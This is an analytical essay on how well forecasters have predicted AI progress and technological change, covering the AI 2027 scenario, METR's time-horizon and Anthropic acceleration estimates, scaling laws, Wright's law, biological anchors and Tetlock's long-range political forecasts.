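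The scenario underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. In it, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd adds that the scenario describes the single course of events its authors thought most likely (their mode), and that their median date was later. The mode and median can differ a lot when progress has more ways to be delayed than to speed up. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving in each of the eight years after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived does not reach 50% until the end of 2030. Anyone who read *AI 2027* as a prediction that these things would probably happen on those dates misunderstood it, although the title makes that an easy mistake.

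Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues' more recent forecasts have moved quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that their dates had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Lifland and colleagues all expected such AI in 2027. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario.

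*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of most of what its authors could measure in 2025 and underestimated AI's contribution to research in late 2026. But METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the old pace. At the lower end of that range, there would be much less reason to move the dates in *AI 2027*.

### The economy changed little

Todd also expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while", as did most other forecasters. They have been right so far, as AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three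 years. Most executives used AI regularly themselves, but on average for only an hour and a half a week.

These forecasts are compatible with AI revenue having grown faster than almost anyone expected, because that revenue is still small relative to the economy. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, and $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of that. AI companies' revenue could triple and still be a small share of the total.

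Forecasters deserve only modest credit for being right about this. National economies rarely change much in two years, so a forecast of no large effect is close to the "no change" baseline and is usually right. The executives made a riskier prediction that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%, so at least one group will be wrong about whether employment rises or falls.

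### Why forecasts of AI's abilities were too slow

In early 2025, forecasters could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but they did not know whether this would last. Todd often hedged by putting his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one, which was sensible because unusually fast growth often slows down again. But the faster trend continued, so everyone who hedged this way underestimated progress on almost every question.

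He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it is a doubling, and Todd says he did not fully appreciate that on a logarithmic scale it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores cannot keep doubling because they cannot exceed 100%, so it is better to think about the odds of a correct answer. Suppose those odds double every few months, starting from a score of 2%. The scores will be roughly

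2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%.

A forecaster who sees the first step and adds two points each time will expect 16% at the end instead of 72%. The odds double at the same rate throughout, so the result is surprising only because steady progress looks slow at first. On FrontierMath, the odds of a correct answer were 2 to 3 at the end of 2025. About nine months later, in September 2026, they were about 16 to 1, more than twenty times higher.

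This calculation can also mislead in the other direction. Scores on many benchmarks stall near the maximum because some questions are faulty, and scores on some benchmarks stay close to zero for years because AI lacks an ability that every question requires. A forecaster still has to decide whether a given test is likely to follow the curve.

Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If so, much of the error came from how he used trends, which he could fix without knowing what would be discovered in the future.

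Acceleration is harder to correct for. If AI speeds up AI research, work that used to take four years may take two, and the date predicted from the old pace will be two years too late. Most forecasters knew this could happen but thought a large speed-up unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%. Superforecasters gave it 8%, rising to 18% if AI first outperformed people on month-long research projects.

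That would be a threefold speed-up. METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold for Anthropic, but that estimate covers only one company and uses a different period for comparison. So the event has not clearly happened, though the 8% chance forecasters gave it already looks low.

### Are there enough surprises to blame the method?

Alexander reports that some forecasting experts see no problem to explain. Good forecasters should sometimes be surprised, and nobody would have written long articles about AI forecasts if AI had progressed as expected. People who study forecasting also cover elections, wars, epidemics and prices, so they may do badly on one subject for a few years by chance alone.

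Whether bad luck could explain the forecasters' misses on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament depends heavily on whether the results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply that the chance of all four was 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, which is too small for bad luck to be a plausible explanation. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If the progress needed to win the gold medal was certain to produce the other three results as well, the chance of all four was the chance of the medal, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The same two calculations for the specialists give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The actual probability for each group is somewhere between its two figures, and the specialists' misses could easily have been ordinary bad luck.

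Agreement between methods has the same weakness, because researchers, traders and modellers read the same news about the same few AI systems. When they all revise their forecasts in the same direction, they are partly repeating one another. This counts against Sarma and colleagues' argument that the move towards earlier AGI dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way.

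Some direct evidence supports the contrary view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were close to the results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was about 20 points too low. These respondents expected AI to do better by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have predicted the results. But they are only one group among several, and people naturally pay more attention to the group that did best.

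The timing of these errors makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in 2022, the tournament's participants underestimated it for the years to 2025, and most of the LEAP panel underestimated it for 2026. A single burst of progress could explain one of these errors, but it explains all three less easily, because the LEAP panellists could have known about the first two and allowed for them. The pattern is strongest among superforecasters, who do well on most other subjects. They may be relying on a habit that usually works, expecting that dramatic change will not happen soon.

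So far, long-range forecasts can only have proved too slow, because their dates have not arrived. A 2023 forecast that AI would probably solve a Millennium problem by 2050 could already have proved too slow, but nobody can show before 2050 that it was too fast. Any count of long-range forecasts that events have already overtaken will therefore make forecasters look too slow, even if they were well calibrated. Short-range forecasts do not have this problem, because their dates pass whether or not the event happens.

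Short-range accuracy also does little to settle the argument about when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when a machine will be able to do people's jobs. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 9%.

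## Which features of technological change have proved predictable?

Forecasters have done much better at predicting the cost of things people already make than at predicting inventions or their effects. Solar power is the best-known success. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to 82 cents in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year on average. Forecasters could extend that trend without knowing which improvement engineers would find next. If many technologies behave this way, some aspects of technology can be forecast a decade ahead.

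### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but many other technologies have followed a more general version, in which cost falls by about the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so it is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. If μ is −0.10, for example, cost falls by about 9.5% a year, because e^(−0.10) is about 0.905.

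In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found a different pattern in the cost of building aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If that share is 20% and a unit costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000, it will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and about $51 after 8,000. The usual explanation is that people get better at making something as they make more of it.

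The two laws often give the same forecast. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative output doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost with every doubling is also a steady yearly fall. For example, if cost falls by 20% per doubling and output doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7% a year. The forecasts differ when production suddenly speeds up or stalls. The difference also matters to governments, because buying solar panels early makes them cheaper sooner under Wright's law but has no effect on their cost if only time matters. Farmer and Lafond describe a 2013 comparison in which the two laws were about equally accurate. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes that comparison's finding that Wright's law did slightly better.

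### Testing the trend on 53 technologies

Past trends are not laws of nature and may not continue, so Farmer and Lafond tested how accurate forecasts would have been if people had always assumed that they would. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they took only the six most recent years of data available at that point, extended the average rate of change, and compared the result with actual costs up to 20 years later. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

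The technologies improved at very different rates.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% |
| Transistors | 39% |
| Solar modules | 10% |
| PVC plastic | 7% |
| Milk (United States) | 2% |

Farmer and Lafond modelled the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage of silicon makes solar modules 15% more expensive one year, the next forecast starts from the higher price, with no expected return to the earlier trend.

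A forecaster looking τ years ahead will make two kinds of error. One comes from future shocks, which add up over τ years and contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The other comes from the estimate of the drift. An average of m past yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake for τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ². Together, these give

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

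Suppose log cost falls by 0.10 a year and K is 0.15, as for solar modules, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. Five years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (5 + 25/20), or about 0.14, so the standard deviation is about 0.375. The expected fall in log cost is 0.5, so one standard deviation either side gives a fall of 0.125 to 0.875, and cost falls by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20), or 0.9, and the same one-standard-deviation range has cost falling by a factor of 2.9 to 19. About a third of outcomes should land outside these ranges.

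The simple formula's ranges are too narrow. In the test, mean squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, largely because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula widens the ranges in the example, so that the cost falls by a factor of 1.0–2.7 after five years and 2–27 after twenty. A forecaster can therefore say that the cost will probably at least halve in twenty years. That is useful for choosing between technologies that improve by 10% and 1% a year, but much less useful for setting a price for 2046.

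The errors otherwise roughly matched the corrected formula, although progress was slightly slower than the trend at horizons beyond 11 years. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. This is one of the few large tests of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and it is strong evidence against the claim that all such forecasts fail.

However, the evidence at the longest horizons is weaker than one would expect from 6,391 forecasts. Only nine of the 53 cost histories are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead, and many of the forecasts overlap. The sample is also unusual, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals.

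A more serious problem is that Farmer and Lafond used the full cost histories to decide which technologies were improving, and dropped 13 that were not, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Nuclear and solar power were both new in the late 1950s. Nuclear power then became two or three times as expensive, while solar modules became about 2,000 times cheaper. A forecaster in 1960 had no long trend to extend for either one. The test therefore supports extending a trend in a technology that people already know is improving, but it does not help predict which new technologies will improve.

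Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, and gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. By 2024, European wholesalers were selling standard modules for less than 20 cents a watt, well below the central forecast but within the range of error.

Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar use did much worse. They noted that if past growth continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. They had warned that production departs from exponential growth more than cost does. The International Energy Agency also made a large error, but in the other direction. Its optimistic scenario had solar reaching only 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks much too slow.

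### Trends against experts

A trend is useful only if it predicts better than the alternatives, and for technology costs the main alternative is asking experts, whose record is mixed at best. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts made by applying Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available at the time. They checked both sets against costs in 2019. The median forecasts from the two laws were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges of error were wider, so they were more likely to include the actual costs.

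But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, as governments and markets came to favour cleaner technologies. The six results are therefore not independent. The comparison is still a good reason for forecasters to start from the trend, but it also shows that related technologies can depart from their trends at the same time and in the same direction.

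### Scaling laws and computing power

AI developers have found regularities that resemble Wright's law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, changes with the resources used to train it. When neither data nor model size was a bottleneck, loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and this relationship held over a more than millionfold range of computation.

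OpenAI later used such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss before it had finished training the model. The prediction was accurate, though it was based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

The general form of the first scaling laws held up better than their details. Loss kept falling smoothly as computation increased, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation. Anyone who had used the 2020 paper to plan a training run would have wasted a lot of money.

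A forecast of a model's loss also does not show what the model will be able to do. OpenAI did predict how well GPT-4 would do on part of a programming test, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The 2020 laws did not cover that kind of training, so nobody could have used them to forecast how much it would help.

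According to Globaia, a website that presents data on AI, the amount of computation itself has grown about fivefold a year. This trend has a limit, because only part of the growth comes from cheaper chips and the rest comes from higher spending. If a company spent $1 billion on a training run and tripled its spending every year, one run would cost $59 trillion after ten years, or roughly half of what the world economy now produces in a year.

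Growth that depends on spending therefore has to slow within about a decade, which is a fairly safe long-range forecast. But it may not have to slow before 2030. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the obstacles to continued growth in computation, power and data until then, and judged that companies could probably overcome each one.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

Computation is an input, and people mostly want to know about results. The most widely quoted measure of results is METR's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR has people and AI systems attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.

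A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Many people misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and sometimes completed the rest.

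When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

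| Forecast from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 6 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 27 hours |
| Result | About 40 hours |

Growth stayed exponential, but a forecast based on the long-run rate was about seven times too low after 20 months. A forecaster using that rate would have expected 40-hour tasks in mid-2028. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since 2025.

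Forecasters who allowed for a faster trend did better. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent speed-up lasted. By March, one model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. That judgment may be too harsh, because she had given a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, so the November result was well within the range she had thought possible.

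The horizons themselves are quite uncertain. That 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported that it had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the other times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in these human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth rate is still correct. The rate would be wrong if the error grew with the difficulty of the tasks, which could happen if METR gave the hardest ones to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

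### A trend that broke in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Because the benchmarks range from easy to hard, the index can still compare models when they all score near the maximum on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training had improved by about 6 points a year, while the best models overall had improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Extending the slower trend to November 2026 would have given a forecast of about 146. OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April 2025, and the record in November 2026 was 174.

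The faster trend did much better, but over a much shorter period. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026. For 12 November it gave a central forecast of 168 and a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the record was at the top of the range. One result is only weak evidence that the trend has broken again.

A break in a trend is easier to see afterwards than at the time. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that the pace had risen from about 8 to 15 points a year. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both measures support a faster pace since 2024, though forecasters could not be sure of it then.

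METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that the pace has increased again. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

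The estimate depends a lot on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, most of which it tentatively credited to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

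If AI speeds up AI research, forecasters can't simply extend a steady trend. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. To see why, suppose the next step of progress takes six months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The total, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, never exceeds 12 months, however many steps there are. But if each step takes 90% as long as the one before, the total approaches 60 months, and if the steps stop getting shorter, the total grows without limit.

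A forecaster cannot tell from one measured speed-up which of these to expect. METR compared curves in March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted the time horizons much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity, but nearly all of the acceleration at Anthropic came later. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so nobody could tell from the data where growth would stop.

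### From faster computers to human-level AI

Even a perfect forecast of a trend gives no date for human-level AI unless the forecaster knows what level is enough. Hans Moravec proposed a level for computing power in 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected affordable computers to reach that in the 2020s.

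Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of argument in 1999. According to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), Kurzweil predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029 by combining Moore's law with an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 100 times Moravec's. If the computing power of machines doubles every 18 months, it grows a hundredfold in about ten years, so the two estimates lead to dates only a decade apart. The main attraction of the method is that, with such fast exponential growth, even a huge uncertainty about the brain creates only a modest uncertainty about the date.

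Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. In 2022 a graphics card that cost $1,600 could do nearly 10¹⁴ simple calculations a second. In 2011 Japan's K computer passed the 10¹⁶ calculations a second that Kurzweil thought a mind would need, but nobody then knew how to program it to hold an ordinary conversation. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but they had no comparable trend for predicting when people would learn how to build one.

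### Biological anchors

Cotra tried to fill this gap in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, or AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and answered by comparing training with several biological processes.

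In the lowest of her estimates, training takes as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, does 10²⁴ operations. In the highest, developers have to repeat the work of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Four other estimates, mostly based on how much data a neural network the size of the brain might need, were in between. She gave each a weight and reserved about 10% for the possibility that even the highest was too low. She then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would get more efficient and companies' spending would grow. Her median date was about 2050.

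Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to how much the other needs. He compared the approach to predicting that AGI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses. In his view, the computation required depends on which algorithm people find, so a forecaster who does not know the algorithm cannot know the requirement. He thought Moravec had already failed for this reason.

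Holden Karnofsky replied that he used the report to set rough bounds on the date, not to pick a year. He argued that if people could eventually afford to build AI by brute force, better ideas would only make it arrive sooner, so it would be strange to be confident that AI will take far longer than the report suggests. This is a good reply to someone who is sure that AI is centuries away, but it does not justify a median of 2050, and Yudkowsky expected AI before then.

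Later evidence about Cotra's inputs supports both sides. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. Yudkowsky was right that algorithms could overwhelm the rest of the calculation. But researchers could measure algorithmic progress as a trend, so forecasting it was less hopeless than he suggested. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040.

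### When there is no trend to extend

In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil argues that trends are often more reliable than first principles for forecasting progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, he prefers to reason from first principles, considering how hard the task is, what resources the human brain uses for it, and how much training data exists.

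His evidence is that people who forecast AI by extrapolating from its existing abilities kept missing new ones. In 2013, the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could write rules for, just as neural networks were making this untrue. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omitted answering questions, programming and mathematics, which became some of its most important uses.

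Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the roughly 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, and multiplied the resulting 4.6% of tasks by a modest saving on each. Erdil accepts this estimate for AI slightly better than that of 2024, but objects that AI will learn to do many tasks outside the 20%.

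Erdil's argument about human-level AI starts from the existence of the human brain. Anyone with as much computing power as a brain, as much computation for training as a brain uses in 30 years, as much data as a person sees, and an equally good learning algorithm could build a system that matches the brain. He thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks but lack the algorithm.

He then estimates how much computation developers will need to find it. He estimates that they have used up to 10³⁰ operations so far and that evolution could have used at most 10⁴⁵, and he treats every power of ten in between as equally likely to be enough. If the developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but adds that the true figure is probably higher because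 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

This estimate is a catch-all calculated with a formula. If Erdil had chosen 10³⁶ as the upper limit, the same calculation would have given 50% instead of 20%, and we can't tell from the data on computing power which limit is better. His argument about the order in which abilities will arrive is more convincing. In March 2025 he used Moravec's paradox to predict that scientific reasoning would be easier for AI than seeing and moving. AI's success in mathematics since then fits that forecast.

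The abilities whose arrival is hardest to predict may be the ones that matter most for further progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November 2026, covers tasks that require judgement as well as tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check each answer. It is harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

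Models might still acquire this kind of judgement as a by-product of other training, as they did with some abilities that Ng left out. But their success rate is zero, which gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. Until models start to produce some useful designs, anyone forecasting when an AI could run its own research has a good trend for the programming but only first principles for the judgement.

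## What can forecasters still say, and how should it be used?

Many decisions about AI depend on outcomes that no trend describes, such as whether governments will restrict it or which countries will build it. The best evidence on how far ahead people can foresee such outcomes comes from Philip Tetlock, who has scored forecasts about world politics since the 1980s.

### How quickly accuracy fades

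For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists over nearly two decades, mostly about the next one to five years. The specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. When forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic growth, they also had trouble beating a simple rule based on how often such changes had happened before. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the summary, often given by commentators, that the book proved experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but the book had no data that could show whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

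Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the tournament's questions were about events only one to six months away. In a footnote, Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished chart of how accuracy changed with the time left before a question closed. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1.

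Ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5 when forecasting about 375 days ahead. Superforecasters did much better, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the chart covers only about a year, so it doesn't show how accurate forecasts are after ten years.

The chart may also exaggerate how much easier the near future is to predict. Some of the questions asked whether something would happen by a fixed date, and these get easier as the date approaches because less time is left for it to happen. Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of striking a region within a year, and the risk is the same every day. After six months without one, the chance for the rest of the year is 29%, and after eleven months it is 6%. Forecasts made later in the year will tend to be more accurate, even if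 the forecaster has learned nothing more about what causes earthquakes.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock also collected some forecasts that looked much further ahead. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters, and in 1997 he asked 34, how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

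The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The table shows some of the average probabilities.

| Country | Nuclear experts | Other forecasters | Declared itself nuclear in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

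The experts' Brier score at 25 years was about 0.05. Five of the 42 nuclear questions resolved "yes", counting twice the countries that Tetlock asked about in both years. Someone who knew this rate in advance and gave every country a 12% chance would have scored about 0.10, which is worse. The experts could therefore tell which countries were dangerous, and Sempere's objection that a low score may only reflect how rarely anything happens does not hold for the nuclear questions.

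Border changes were harder to forecast. Nine of the 40 questions resolved "yes", so a forecast of 22.5% on every question would have scored about 0.17, and the forecasters scored about 0.15. People who had written about secession and border disputes did no better than people who had not. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), reports that the nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 between 5 and 25 years, while AUC on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

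The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to what he calls causal regularity. Every country that wants a nuclear weapon needs much the same things, including enriched uranium or plutonium, engineers, and a threat serious enough to justify the cost, while the reasons borders change differ from place to place. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that four questions would reproduce most of the experts' nuclear forecasts: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, whether allies could reassure it, and whether pressure or rewards could make it stop.

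This is very little evidence. Only three countries became nuclear powers, only 15 of the 47 participants counted as nuclear experts, and Tetlock admits to choosing questions that gave the experts a chance to do well. Different events would also have changed the scores. If Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the experts' lead would have grown slightly, because they had thought it more likely than the others did. But they had also put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, against the others' 18%, so if a war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse on that question than everyone else.

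Still, a single good exception refutes the claim that nobody can forecast political events 25 years ahead. It is less useful for forecasting the more distant future. The experts put the chance of nuclear war within a century at 40% and the others put it at 42%, so knowing which group was better at 25 years hardly changes the estimate.

### Why this may not carry over to new technology

By 1997 the atomic bomb was 52 years old, and forecasters knew how it worked, how long other countries had taken to build one, and which countries were trying. They only had to predict who would copy it. Some questions about AI are similar, such as which countries will have a data centre above a given size in 2036. The answers depend on chips, electricity, money and export rules, which people can already study. Asking when someone will build the first AGI is more like asking in 1920 when someone would build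 the first atomic bomb, before anybody had discovered neutrons or fission.

The causes also have to stay the same. A country needed enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear weapon in 2022, just as it had in 1988. An AI forecaster cannot be sure that the resources limiting progress today will still limit it in ten years, particularly if AI does more of the research.

MIT's magazine *Technology Review* publishes lists of expected breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 of these breakthroughs 10 to 15 years after they were listed and found that only four had reached $10 billion in sales. It found the magazine's forecasts much less accurate than intelligence analysts' forecasts of political events. That comparison is unfair to the magazine, because an invention can work and matter without earning $10 billion. Still, the comparison is a reason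 not to assume that skill at political forecasting extends to technology.

### Can AI systems see further?

Since 2024, researchers have run contests between human forecasters and AI systems. These systems typically break a question into smaller ones, search the news, ask several models for a probability and combine the answers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of these systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI.

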